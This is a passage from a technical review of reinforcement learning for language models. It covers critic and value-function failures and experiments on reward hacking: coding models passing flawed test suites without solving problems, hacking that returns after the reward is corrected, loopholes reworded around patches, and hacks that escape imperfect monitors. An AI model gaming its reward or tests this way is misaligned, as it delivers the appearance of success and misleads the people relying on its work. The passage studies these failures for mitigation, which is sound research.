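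They conclude that the model comes to favour early tokens and so writes less. However, the low estimate at the prompt raises the advantage of any first token, so the policy changes only because some first tokens gain more than others. "42" already looks like a complete answer, so the critic's estimate jumps from 0 to 1.0 and the token gets an advantage of 1.00, against 0.90 for "17", the first token of the working. If the working took 100 tokens and the estimate rose by 0.01 with each, its first token would get only 0.20. Both routes earn the same reward, but the longer one passes through more text that the critic underrates, and at λ = 0.95 those low estimates reduce the first token's advantage. At λ = 1 both first tokens would get 1.00 and the preference for short answers would disappear.

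### Pretraining the critic and separating the two settings of λ

The first remedy, value pretraining, corrects the critic before the policy starts to learn. Yuan and colleagues froze the policy, had it answer many problems, and trained the critic to predict each answer's final reward from every token. In the example, every estimate would rise to 1.0 and every advantage would fall to zero. When they started reinforcement learning with this critic, answer length did not collapse. Because the reward was unchanged, this is strong evidence that the critic's starting point had caused the collapse.

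The critic's prediction error fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast phase as learning the right range of values, and the slow phase as learning which tokens improve the chance of success. The slow phase affected performance on AIME problems. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, models whose critics were pretrained for 50, 100 and 150 steps solved 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1% of the problems, respectively. The researchers suspect that the critic pretrained for 150 steps overfitted.

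The second remedy, decoupled GAE, uses different values of λ for the critic and the policy. When λ is 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the critic's training target. Nearly all the rest comes from bootstrapping, so a bad initial estimate can last a long time. Yuan and colleagues therefore set λ to 1 for the critic but kept it below 1 for the policy, because noise harms policy updates more. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, policy values of 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1 gave AIME scores of 34.3%, 41.3%, 41.9% and 29.4%, respectively.

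Yue, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, tested both remedies again within a set of seven changes to PPO. They also worked at ByteDance, and several of them had worked on the earlier study, so this is a repetition and not an independent one. They used the same base model but gave it no example solutions first. The table compares AIME scores, in per cent:

| Training method | Yuan and colleagues | VAPO |
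|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without value pretraining | Not reported | 11 |
| Full method without separate λ settings | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Comparison without a critic | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO, a variant of GRPO) |

The first study lacked this entry, so it could not show what pretraining contributes once the λ settings are separate. VAPO's score of 11 without pretraining shows that the contribution is large. Yue and colleagues report the same collapse in that run, and say that under ordinary PPO the model answers without reasoning, as the arithmetic example would predict.

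The effect of separate λ settings in the first study is harder to interpret. The run without separate settings and the run with a policy λ of 1 scored identically on three of the four measures, so both may have used a λ of 1 throughout. In that case, the drop from 41.9% to 29.4% would be due to noisier policy updates rather than to the reward failing to reach the critic. Yuan and colleagues' headline improvement, from 5.6% to 49.0%, also compares runs with different length limits. At the longer limit, their method scored 48.8% and GRPO scored 38.9%.

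VAPO also adjusts the policy's λ to the length l of each answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With α = 0.05, an answer of 10,000 tokens gets a λ of 0.998. The final reward then carries substantial weight for roughly the last 500 tokens, compared with about 20 tokens at a fixed λ of 0.95. Without this adjustment, the score fell from 60% to 45%. Tokens near the beginning of a long answer still depend almost entirely on the critic's estimates, so the method needs a good critic.

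Other groups have since varied how the critic is initialized. *S3AC* (2026) pretrained a critic for a 35-billion-parameter model on answers from several policies instead of one. This made the critic more accurate early in training and the model ended up performing better, although the single-policy and multi-policy versions also used different amounts of data. *Le Critique* (2026) avoids the reward model by initializing the critic as a copy of the base language model with a new output head. Twenty steps of pretraining were enough for this critic to outperform a simple average of rewards when it also received useful information hidden from the policy.

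### Limiting the size of the reward

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small chatbot model, against a learned reward model that the policy could exploit. At regular intervals, another language model compared the chatbot's answers to test prompts with its answers from before reinforcement learning. The chatbot's win rate rose with the reward model's average score until the score reached about 6, then fell as the score kept rising. One model, asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, strung technical and space-related words together into nonsense.

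Capping the reward at 5, or making the penalty for departing from the original chatbot ten times stronger, reduced the damage. Fu and colleagues' own remedy, Preference As Reward (PAR), passes the score through a sigmoid:

reward used in training = σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is the score of the new answer and r_ref is the score of an answer from the original chatbot to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the result is the predicted probability that an annotator would prefer the new answer. Raising r − r_ref from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 6 to 7 adds only 0.0016. The policy therefore gains reward quickly at first, but training then puts little pressure on it to reach extreme scores. By default the method averages over ten reference answers, but using one worked about as well.

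After one pass through the training prompts, PAR had a higher win rate than ordinary PPO and seven other countermeasures. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it led the other methods by at least five percentage points. During a second pass, the win rates of the two next-best methods declined while PAR's stayed high. Ordinary PPO eventually collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, but PAR remained stable. On Qwen3-4B-Base, neither method showed clear reward hacking, and PAR made little difference. Fu and colleagues say that PAR does little to raise the best win rate reached during training. Its main advantage is that developers have more time to stop training before performance declines.

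They also propose an explanation that involves the critic. They hypothesize that large rewards make the critic harder to train because the totals it has to predict become more variable. Its errors would then produce unstable advantages and overly large policy updates. In their measurements, the critic's loss was lower and steadier under PAR.

The loss curves are weak evidence for the claim, because squared error shrinks whenever the rewards do. A critic that is wrong by a tenth of the reward range has a squared error of 0.36 if rewards span 6 points and 0.01 if they span 1, although its relative accuracy is the same. The accompanying theorem adds little, because it bounds the variance of the total reward by 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million at the γ of 0.999 used for PPO. The variance of a single final reward between 0 and 1 already can't exceed 0.25.

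Fu and colleagues' data also suggest a simpler explanation. The reward model's predicted preference matched the judged win rate fairly well up to about 0.8 and less well above that. Limiting the reward would then help by weakening the policy's incentive to reach the high scores where the reward model is less accurate, whatever the critic does.

The GRPO runs help separate these explanations because GRPO has no critic. On Llama3.1-8B, the raw score kept rising under GRPO while the win rate fell from about 68% to 52%. With PAR, the win rate ended near 62%. Even without a critic, then, large rewards can lead to reward hacking and limiting them can help.

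A different failure appeared only in methods with a critic. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B first showed reward hacking, but then its reward-model score also collapsed and its win rate fell to zero. The second stage was not reward hacking, because the proxy reward fell. Advantage Actor-Critic, which also uses a critic, collapsed on both Gemma models, while no run collapsed under GRPO, which has no critic. This is consistent with a failing critic destabilising training, but the methods also differed in learning rate and run length. The critics also started as copies of the reward model, a practice that Yuan and colleagues found harmful in mathematics.

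Limiting the reward does not remove an artefact. In the earlier two-answer example, the honest answer scores 1.0 and the artefact answer 1.3. With the honest answer as the reference, PAR turns these into 0.50 and 0.57, so the chatbot still learns to use the stock phrase. GRPO can undo much of the limit, because it divides by each group's standard deviation. Three answers that lead the reference by 5, 6 and 7 points get PAR rewards of 0.9933, 0.9975 and 0.9991. After the division, the highest-scoring answer has an advantage of about +1.0, not far below the +1.2 without PAR. This may partly explain why PAR only reduced the hacking on Llama3.1-8B.

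### Testing the critic directly

A bounded reward does not guarantee reasonable value estimates either. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached a nearly perfect score. All rewards were 0 or 1, but with a policy λ of 0.99 the critic predicted values outside that range and training became unstable. Forcing the critic's output to lie between 0 and 1 made training stable. This supports the second half of Fu and colleagues' hypothesis, that bad value estimates can disrupt training, but shows that large rewards need not be the cause.

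Qi and colleagues found that explained variance, a common check on critics, can fail. It measures the share of the variation in the training targets that the critic's predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, and *T1* (2026), which describes training command-line agents, notes that below 0 the critic adds noise to the advantages instead of removing it. Qi and colleagues saw the score quickly approach 1 while training was still unstable. With bootstrapped targets, a critic's predictions can closely match its own earlier estimates and still be wrong about the reward. Scoring the critic against the final rewards avoids this problem. Anyone checking whether a critic still overvalues an artefact after a correction would need to do the same.

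Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, stopping 64 answers at 19 intermediate points each and having the policy finish the answer from every point between 128 and 256 times. The share of correct completions from a point is a good estimate of its true value. This share changed sharply at some points, as expected when a solution takes a right or wrong turn, but the critic's estimate hardly changed. The critic could tell good answers from bad ones overall but missed most of the changes within an answer.

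These critics had been trained with a λ of 1, the setting that Yuan and colleagues recommend. Every token in an answer then has the same target, the final reward R. For an answer with T tokens and estimates v₁ to v_T, the loss splits into two parts:

average of (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of the estimates

where v̄ is the average estimate. The second part penalises any variation within the answer. This alone cannot fully explain the flat estimates, because with unlimited data the true values would still minimise the expected loss. Li, Yan and colleagues identify a second cause. Neighbouring tokens share almost all their preceding text, so they push the critic's weights in nearly the same direction, and their estimates move together.

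The proposed remedy is to train the critic only at points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through an answer, plus a fourth near the end of very long answers. This reduced the error in value changes within answers by 36%, 11% and 21% at the first three points. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 48.5% to 50.5% for one with 8 billion. GRPO scored 39.3% and 47.9%, respectively. The placement of the points matters, since three random points did slightly worse than ordinary PPO.

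A critic with flat estimates would also respond less to an artefact. In the two-answer example, an accurate critic raises its estimate from 1.15 to 1.30 when the stock phrase appears. A flat critic's estimate would rise much less, so it would do less to single out the phrase, although the reward would still favour answers that contain it. None of these studies tested this prediction. Li, Yan and colleagues rewarded correct answers in mathematics, as did Qi and colleagues in their main experiments, so neither group had a reward model with a known artefact for the critic to learn. Fu and colleagues used an exploitable reward model, but they tracked the critic's loss, which does not show how the critic values particular words or phrases.

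### What removing the critic can cure

GRPO removes the errors described above that belong to the critic: the low estimates for early tokens, the predictions outside the reward's range and the targets built from old estimates. Wei and colleagues measured what this is worth by asking how closely an average update points in the direction that would raise the reward fastest. They approximate this agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, by

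c/√(1 + ν/B)

where B is the number of attempts per update, ν is the amount of noise and c is the agreement that remains when there is no noise. Larger batches reduce the noise but cannot raise the result above c, and a biased critic lowers c.

Suppose a method with a critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and one without has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 attempts per update, the agreement is 0.57 with the critic and 0.30 without it. The two methods are equal at 1,500 attempts, and at 10,000 the agreement is 0.80 with the critic and 0.95 without it. In Wei and colleagues' measurements on a simulated running robot, critics that relied heavily on bootstrapping lost more agreement as training went on. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 attempts per update, but no version of PPO led with 1,024 or more.

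The quantity c measures agreement with the reward used in training. If a reward model overrates long answers, a method with a c of 1 follows that error more closely than one with a c of 0.8. Removing the critic therefore does not protect against a biased reward, as the GRPO runs on Llama3.1-8B showed.

Pretraining the critic does not remove every pressure on answer length. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model with PPO on four problems that it never solved, so every answer earned −0.5. During training, the answers grew longer and the loss fell. Fatemi and colleagues attribute this to PPO averaging the loss over an answer's tokens. They argue that when λ is below 1, averaging favours long answers when the reward is negative and short ones when it is positive. This effect cannot easily explain the collapse that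 Yuan and colleagues saw, because pretraining the critic stopped the collapse without changing how PPO averages the loss.

GRPO has a similar tendency, according to Fatemi and colleagues. A wrong answer gets a negative advantage on every token, including its end marker, so training makes the model less likely to stop at that point. When every answer in a group fails, only the penalty for departing from the original model remains. When this happened in their test on unsolvable problems, the shortest answers became much shorter. Both effects can occur without a critic or a reward model that prefers a particular length.

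Removing the critic also removes its value estimates for individual tokens. StepFun's *open reasoner zero* reports that a learned critic gave repetitive loops more negative advantages than GRPO did. If a correct answer contains a loop, GRPO reinforces the loop along with the solution. The finding is compatible with flat critics, since a long loop may be easier to detect than a single wrong step. But this critic learned from a reward for correct answers, and a critic trained on a reward model that overrated repetition would have the opposite effect.

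## Experiments that correct the reward during or after training

Researchers can test whether a habit learned from a flawed reward persists by correcting the reward and continuing to train the same model. Few have done this with a language model. The most detailed such experiment used GRPO, which has no critic, so it provides evidence about the behaviour and the model's ability to resume it, but not about outdated value estimates. Other researchers repaired a reward model, edited the training examples, or observed hacking fade and return without intervening.

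### Switching a coding model to the intended reward

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming-contest problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite with three known weaknesses, each of which let a program pass without solving the problem. A complete suite supplied the intended reward, which the researchers at first measured but did not train on. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed suite and less than 0.1 on the complete one.

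The pass rate on the flawed suite climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete one peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Hacking became frequent only late in training. The hack rate, the share of the model's programs that were hacks, stayed at or above 0.25 from about step 164, a point the researchers call sustained onset, and later levelled off near 0.65.

At each checkpoint they also tested how well the model could explain the flaw. They showed it a problem with a finished program and asked whether the program solves the problem, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and whether there is a specific way it could pass such a suite despite failing the task. Two other language models graded each answer from 0 to 5, and human auditors agreed with the grades on 92% of a sample. The probe score is the share of a fixed set of hacking programs for which all three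 answers scored at least 4. Beigi and colleagues call the ability it measures PRIME, after the title of their paper.

The model could answer these questions long before it hacked much. Its answers on correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, those on what a test suite would accept at step 47, and those on the specific mechanism at step 103. The combined probe score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. It also predicted hacking better than the current hack rate alone did. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, the hack rate 20 steps later was 5% for those with a low probe score and 37% for those with a high one.

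At step 180, with the hack rate at 0.40 and the probe score at 0.74, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies on different rewards, without telling the model about the change. In the copy that switched to the intended reward, the hack rate fell to 0.06 within 20 steps and later to 0.03, and the share of programs that passed both suites recovered towards 0.49. The probe score hardly moved, staying near 0.73 over those 20 steps and ending at 0.71. After 80 steps on the intended reward, Beigi and colleagues brought the flawed reward back, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

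So the correction removed most of the behaviour, and quickly, but the model kept the ability to resume it.

### How much faster the habit came back

The researchers describe the return as 7.5 times faster than the original onset. That ratio is correct but easy to misread, because the two counts have different starting points. The 164 steps are counted from a model that had not yet found the shortcuts, and the 22 steps from one that still used them in 3% of its programs. In the original run, the hack rate rose mainly over the last sixty steps. If that run ended at about step 200, the rise began near step 140 and took about 24 steps to reach sustained onset, which is hardly slower than the return. On this reading, the model returned to hacking sooner because it didn't have to search for a shortcut again, and it adopted the shortcut at about the same speed both times.

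The remaining 3% matters because GRPO can reinforce hacking only in groups that contain a hack. If the model writes eight programs per problem and its hacks are spread evenly across problems, a 3% hack rate puts at least one hack in about a fifth of the groups. At a rate of one in ten thousand, only about one group in 1,250 would contain one. Training can therefore begin to reinforce the remaining hacking almost immediately. Hacking also returned about as quickly as it had fallen. In log-odds, the scale on which a policy's logits move, it fell by 2.3 in the 20 steps after the correction and rose by 2.4 in the 22 steps after the correction was reversed. Explaining these figures does not require assuming that the model kept a hidden goal and waited for a chance to pursue it.

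A fairer comparison would be to train a copy of the starting model on the intended reward for the same 260 steps and then expose it to the flawed reward. Any speed-up over that copy would be due to the history of hacking rather than to general practice at programming.

The researchers trained another copy on random rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Over 70 steps, its probe score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15, the level at which an honest model starts, and it produced hack-like programs only 4% to 7% of the time. By contrast, a copy for which the researchers had fixed all three weaknesses ended with a probe score of 0.73. Beigi and colleagues conclude that any coherent reward, including the intended one, preserves the ability, and that only an incoherent reward lets it decay. Random reward does not solve the problem, because it also gives the model no reason to write correct programs.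 It may also have damaged the model's general ability to explain code, although the score did not drop below the honest model's starting level, which is some evidence against this.

That branch hacked about as rarely as the corrected copy, but its probe score had fallen. The researchers report restoring the flawed reward only after training on the intended one. If they had also restored it in that branch, a slow return of hacking would have suggested that the ability measured by the probe drives the relapse, and a fast return would have suggested that it does not.

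### What the probe measures

A high probe score means that the model can explain how a given program might pass a weak test suite without solving the task. A competent code reviewer could do the same without wanting to cheat. The corrected copy had a probe score of 0.71 and a hack rate of 0.03, which shows that a model can recognize exploits but rarely pursue them.

It is not clear why the score should have fallen. The intended reward scores the programs that the model writes. It never penalises a good explanation of what is wrong with someone else's program, and recognising wrong solutions helps in writing correct ones. The questions also refer to "a limited proxy evaluator" in general, not to the suite that currently supplies the reward. A model that had noticed the correction and adjusted to it perfectly should therefore still answer that a weak suite would accept the program, because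 that remains true. Testing what the model now expects would require asking it how the current reward would score the program.

Other results in the same paper also suggest that the ability is more like a precondition for frequent hacking than a drive to hack. After training on the flawed reward, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had the highest probe score of the models in that comparison, 0.82, but its hack rate of 0.48 was lower than those of the other instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning raised the probe score in all three model families. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had both a low probe score, 0.10, and a low hack rate, 0.08.

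There is some evidence that it plays a causal part. Beigi and colleagues found directions in the network's internal activations that corresponded to the three questions. When they removed all three during use, the hack rate dropped by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding problems fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. The removal also suppressed partly correct programs that passed the flawed suite and increased plain failures, so they do not offer it as a clean remedy. The hack rate can drop by 26 points only in a model that hacks at least that often, so this result cannot describe the corrected copy. It remains unknown whether the same directions had no effect in that copy or whether something else suppressed their effect.

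The probe score cannot replace the missing critic because it measures what the model can explain rather than how much reward the model predicts for hacking.

### Repairing the reward model

Beigi and colleagues could switch to the intended reward because they had a complete test suite. Developers who train on human preferences have no such suite, so they can only repair the reward model and hope the repair is good enough.

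Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues tried this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), with a model that writes a counsellor's replies to patients. The reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. They measured quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark of simulated counselling conversations that a judge rates from 1 to 6. When they trained on the reward model alone, its score kept rising, while the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last fifty steps. The replies also became repetitive, and the share that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

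The researchers then collected about 15,000 new comparisons aimed at these habits. In each pair, the preferred reply showed none of them and the rejected reply showed at least one. They added the pairs to the original 30,000, retrained the reward model and trained the policy on it again. The benchmark score rose and then fell as before. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was 78.5% for the old reward model and 78.6% for the new one, so it didn't reveal the problem or any progress in fixing it.

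The researchers describe the habits that emerged under the retrained reward model as "mostly different" from the old ones, though at least six of the fifteen closely resemble items on the old list of twenty, such as asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words before a question, and offering a menu of answers. Others are new, and two of them, one-word replies and generic sign-offs, are almost the opposite of the old padding. Many of the old habits made replies longer, so the new comparisons may have taught the reward model to overrate short ones. The policy had not been through the earlier training, so any recurring habit must come from remaining flaws in the reward model or from tendencies the starting model already had.

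*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new policies trained on repaired rewards reached near-optimal performance in simulations of traffic control, blood-glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the researchers had used while repairing the reward.

Baldo and colleagues also tested correcting the reward while the policy trains. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and may write a penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to overrate. A second model checks every reply against the current list of penalties and subtracts 0.5 points for each habit it finds. Because these small corrections are made to the reward of one continuing policy, they show directly what happens to a habit once it no longer raises the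 reward.

Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, while common ones fell sharply but continued at low rates until the end of training. These low rates are hard to interpret. The habits may have persisted because the reward model still favoured them apart from the penalty, or the judge may have wrongly flagged an occasional reply. Openings with "Okay" spread just as they had without penalties until a penalty covered them explicitly. The benchmark score averaged 3.84 at the end, well above the 3.39 without penalties. In a parallel experiment on short stories, excessive length apparently vanished from one sample and later returned. The method introduced a penalty for it at step 25 and again at step 45, and it drops a penalty only when no reply in its sample triggers it.

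### Continuing an over-trained policy or starting again

If a repaired reward model can be hacked again, developers may have to repeat the repair several times and decide what to do with the policy between repairs. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared the options over four rounds, using a small chatbot with 410 million parameters. In each round, they gathered comparisons of the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. A much larger reward model replaced the human annotators and supplied the intended reward.

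Restarting every round from the model as it was before reinforcement learning was the most reliable choice, and the gap between proxy and intended reward narrowed from round to round. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average intended reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, while a matched set of restarted policies kept improving. Policies that started each round partway between the previous round's initial and final models improved on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

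The behaviour persisted despite a better reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied after prolonged training. Two features of the design probably also made recovery harder. Training slightly penalised a continued policy for moving away from its starting point in that round, which was the over-trained policy. The new comparisons also came from that policy's answers, so they may have included few good answers for the reward model to learn from. The later reward models were still imperfect, so some of the failure may be new reward hacking.

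PPO normally trains a critic, so this is one of the few experiments on language models in which an outdated value function could have contributed. But the comparison varied only the policy's starting point, so it cannot separate the critic's effect from the policy's.

### Deleting bad examples and correcting them

Some developers encounter reward hacking earlier, as bad examples in a fine-tuning set. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) tested the obvious response, deleting those examples, on Qwen2.5-14B. The fine-tuning set mixed 605 demonstrations of reward hacking with an equal number of harmless examples, and the training was supervised, with no reward or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on this mixture raised the model's score on a hacking scale from 0 to 100 from 20.9 to 63.5, measured on 150 new tasks that a model could game.

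Deleting a quarter of the bad demonstrations before training lowered the score by only 0.2 points. Replacing the same 151 demonstrations with good-faith answers to the same prompts lowered it by 21.0 points, about half of what the bad demonstrations had added. This estimate comes from three training runs and is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 7.9 to 34.0 points. It also fell just short of the 21.3-point threshold for success that Epifano had set in advance.

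The mix of hacked and honest demonstrations explains part of the difference. Deletion left 454 demonstrations on gameable tasks, all of them hacks. Replacement kept the total at 605 and made a quarter of them honest, which gave the model some honest behaviour to imitate. However, the effect was larger than the share of corrected examples, so the mix doesn't fully explain it.

Epifano also tried to repair a model that had learned bad behaviour from harmful medical advice. The experiment measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, so it bears on reward hacking only by analogy. A short round of training on corrected answers lowered that rate from 28.5% to 2.4%. Training on correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%, while the same amount of ordinary chat data lowered it only to 14.9%. Epifano leaves open whether the training removed the tendency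 or only suppressed it. The question matters because the coding model also seemed repaired, with a hack rate of 0.03, but relapsed when the flawed reward was restored.

Correcting the reward falls somewhere between deleting a bad example and replacing it with a corrected one. It lowers the score of the bad answer, which deletion does not do, but the model still has to find the good answer that a corrected example would supply.

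Changing the prompt can stop a model from reward hacking without changing what it has learned. In one experiment in *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers told two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, in the training prompts that the task had a loophole. Both models came to use it almost every time. When the researchers left out that information at test time, the hacking almost entirely stopped. They take this as a sign that the behaviour depended on the prompt and had not become deeply ingrained. That is a reasonable reading of the behaviour, but the models evidently kept the ability to resume it.

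### Hacking that returns under an unchanged reward

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found that hacking can fade and return while the reward stays the same. They used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test, but the models could pass the tests without solving the problem.

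Training went through three phases in all five runs of each model:

1. For about ten steps, the models often tried the shortcut, but most attempts failed and earned little.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
3. After that they went back to the shortcut in a form that worked, and it soon dominated.

By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the test problems when the shortcut was available, and Llama hacked 78.9%. Without the shortcut, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of them, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without it.

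Wu and Tang attribute the return of hacking to the scarcity of reward for honest solutions, and the arithmetic of GRPO supports this explanation. The models wrote a group of 16 programs for each problem. If a model solves a problem honestly 1% of the time, 85% of its groups contain no honest solution. If one program in such a group passes by using the shortcut and the rest fail, that program receives an advantage of about +3.9. In a group with eight honest solutions, one hack and seven failures, the hack and each honest solution would receive only about +0.9, so training would reinforce honest solutions as well as the hack.

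They first tested the explanation on easier problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving these honestly and never returned to the shortcut, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did return to it. They then limited how many correct programs, out of the 256 written per step, could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 shortened the honest phase and made hacking return sooner in both models. This is good evidence that the scarcity of correct programs matters, but the limit also slows down learning to program, so the test does not isolate the effect of reward on the choice between honest solving and the shortcut.

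*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also reports that easier problems slowed and reduced hacking. Doubling the training from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the final hacking rates, so the easier problems had not merely postponed the hacking.

The rebound complicates the use of the word "persistence". Hacking declined in the middle phase without any correction, but only until the model found a version of the shortcut that worked. An observer could have mistaken this temporary decline for unlearning. The rebound also suggests that a correction works better when honest attempts earn reward. Beigi and colleagues gave partial credit for each test passed, which probably helped their model return to honest programming. Wu and Tang gave most of the reward only for a perfect score, and a correction under that rule might have taken much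 longer.

### Closing shortcuts one at a time

Developers seldom find every flaw in a reward at once. In three further branches of the PRIME experiment, the researchers fixed two of the three weaknesses at step 180 and left one open. Each partial fix redirected the hacking but did not reduce it. Within 60 steps, the model had moved to whichever weakness remained. The hack rate through that weakness alone reached 0.49 to 0.61, above the overall rate of 0.40 at step 180, and the weakness accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks in each branch. The model's ability to explain the remaining weakness rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that weakness did.

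Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied the same problem over many more corrections. They built 72 simulated rule systems from areas such as finance and healthcare. A language model wrote plans to score well under the rules, and a second model scored them. Whenever a plan succeeded through a gap in the rules, the system wrote a patch for the gap and added it to the prompt. Later plans that broke a patch earned nothing.

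The researchers extended training in five of these systems from 10 rounds of patching to 100. The best scores mostly came early, but the number of loopholes kept growing to the end. Later plans often reused the mechanism of an earlier exploit, reworded to comply with the patch. The researchers attribute this to the patches, many of which addressed an exploit's visible form but not its mechanism. When they scaled the negative terms in the scoring rules by factors of up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the known ones.

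They also tested the loopholes over five rounds against a shared, growing set of patches. Loopholes found by reinforcement learning survived much longer than those found by an evolutionary search over prompts, although both kinds needed about the same number of separate patches to close. Survival here is a property of the strategy, not of the model's weights. The simulated rules still rewarded the loophole's mechanism, and the model could read every patch in its prompt, so it was responding to a reward that was still faulty. Language models also provided the simulator, the patches and the judging, and real regulators might write better patches.

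Imperfect detection leads to a similar result. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trained a very small model in six environments with monitors that could recognise only some hacks. Penalising the detected hacks or filtering them out of the training data nearly eliminated them, but the model still had high rates of hacks that the monitors missed. The paper proposes confining what the model learns about hacking to a separate part of the network, which developers delete after training. This method aims to remove the ability to hack, which remained in the PRIME experiment after the reward was corrected.

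### Comparing the designs

These experiments differ in what the researchers changed and in whether they kept the same policy after the change. Only experiments that kept the same policy can show whether its earlier behaviour persisted.

| What changed | Study | Same policy before and after? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward, to the intended one | Beigi and colleagues | Yes | Hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.03; the ability to resume remained |
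| The reward model, retrained once | Baldo and colleagues | No | New policy hacked the new reward model |
| The reward model, retrained every round | Wolf and colleagues | In some variants | Continued policies often failed to recover; restarted ones improved |
| The training examples | Epifano | No, in the hacking test | Deletion had almost no effect; correction halved the added hacking |
| Nothing | Wu and Tang | Yes | Hacking faded, then returned |

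The two experiments that continued training a policy under a better reward had opposite results. The coding model's hacking mostly disappeared within 20 steps, while many of the small chatbots never recovered. Model size and the quality of the new reward may explain some of the difference, and so may the timing of the correction. When the coding model's reward was corrected at step 180, 60% of its programs were still not hacks, so the intended reward had many legitimate programs to reinforce. The chatbots had already trained for at least one full round, and their responses had lost much of their variety.

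The hardest case to correct would be a model like Wu and Tang's Phi-4-mini, which used the shortcut 99.9% of the time. If a correction gave every hack the same low score, GRPO could learn only from groups with at least one attempt that wasn't a hack, or about 2% of the model's 16-attempt groups.

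## Audits of reward models

The repairs in the previous section worked only where somebody already knew what was wrong with the reward. An audit looks for faults in the reward model, from which both the policy and the critic would learn them. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is little help in finding these faults. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model, its accuracy barely changed, although a new policy went on to exploit the retrained version. More useful tests change something and measure how the scores, or the behaviour they produce, respond.

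### Altering the input

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks to predict the true reward in simple games from recordings of expert play. This is easier than learning from human comparisons, so the faults the researchers found cannot be due to annotator noise.

In one game, an agent moves around an 11-by-11 grid and earns 1 point for covering a goal block, which appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The reward network received images from before and after each move. Michaud and colleagues computed a saliency map, which shows how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. The output depended almost entirely on the second image. This was suspicious because an agent that has reached the goal hides it, so the second image alone can't show where the goal was. They guessed that the network had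 instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is.

To test the guess, they drew images that never occur in the game. The model's output was close to 1 instead of 0 when there was no goal block, and close to 0 instead of 1 when there were two goal blocks and the agent was on one of them. In normal play, rewarding the absence of a visible goal block gives nearly the right reward, because the goal disappears only when the agent covers it.

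Michaud and colleagues then trained PPO agents in a version of the game with two goals. The learned reward was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, yet the agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. The learned reward's incorrect rule would make an agent fail in a game with an object that deletes the goal blocks, because the agent would head for that object and earn no true reward.

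They also blurred patches of the screen in two Atari games. The predicted reward depended most on the ball in Breakout and on the score display in Seaquest. Seaquest's display changes at the moment the player earns a point, while Breakout's changes one step later. Without the display, the Seaquest predictions became much noisier, though a policy trained on them still achieved a roughly comparable true score.

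Saliency maps are useful for forming a hypothesis, and altered inputs are useful for checking it. Neither method can establish whether a policy will go wrong, and the altered inputs cover only the features the researcher thought of.

### Training a new agent on the finished reward model

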